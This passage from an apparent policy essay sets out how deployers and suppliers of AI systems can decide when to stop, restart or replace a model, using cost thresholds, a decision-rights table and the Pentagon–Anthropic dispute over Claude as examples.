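The right default depends on the cost of stopping a system that is working properly and the cost of leaving a faulty one running. If switching off the hospital's agent overnight costs €2,000 in extra staff, and a real fault would cause €100,000 of harm, the hospital should stop the agent whenever the chance of a real fault is above 2 per cent. If stopping cost €60,000, because patients would go without treatment, the threshold would rise to 60 per cent. The two sides can agree on these figures when they sign, before either has an interest in how a particular alarm is handled. The default can also differ by function, so that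 at the first serious doubt the agent can no longer change prescriptions but can still book appointments.

Letting anyone stop a system is attractive when an action can't be undone. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to rocket launches, where one "no-go" from any station keeps the rocket on the ground. For a service that runs every day, false alarms add up. If five parties can each stop the hospital's assistant, and each does so by mistake one day in 100, the assistant will be off about 18 days a year. It would be better to give that power to one or two named people near the patients and let everyone else demand an answer from them within an hour.

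Different questions also need different final decision-makers.

| Question | Who should prevail | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Is this use lawful? | Courts and legislature | A lawful use may still be beyond what the model can do safely |
| Will the supplier sell for this use? | Supplier | It must say so before the contract begins |
| Is the model reliable enough for the task? | Whichever side is more doubtful, until a joint test | The test needs a date and a pass mark |
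| Should a lawful military operation go ahead? | Government | It may not force an unwilling supplier's model into it |
| Should a running system stop tonight? | The deployer's named person | An authority can overrule a decision to continue |
| May the system restart? | Someone other than the person who wants it back | A deadline for the decision |

The fourth row is the most contestable. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implies that a government may sometimes need to compel a supplier. That argument would be strong in a war with only one adequate model, but it is weak with several suppliers willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. Under the last row, an evaluator could have had a week to approve or refuse OpenAI's October restart.

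Finally, a customer can risk disagreeing with its supplier only if it can replace the supplier. The Pentagon considered the danger urgent enough to act without a prior hearing, yet allowed six months for removing Claude. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out the contradiction in requiring the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use it.

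Mondaq describes contractors certifying that they no longer used Claude, rebuilding internal tools on other models, and removing it from their drafting, coding and document review. After the August ruling, Mondaq advised them that Anthropic was a viable option again. A firm that switched back immediately would have had 29 days before the appeals court upheld the other exclusion. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* now advises contractors to treat that exclusion as binding unless a court or agency changes it.

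A deployer can prepare for this at modest cost by keeping its instructions, test conversations and logs in a form that works with more than one model, and by running its tests on a second supplier's model whenever it updates the first. It should also compare the notice period in its contract with the time it needs to switch models. If the bank needs six weeks to move its customer-service agent to another model but has only 30 days' notice, it will have no agent for 12 days and will need enough trained staff to answer customers during that time.
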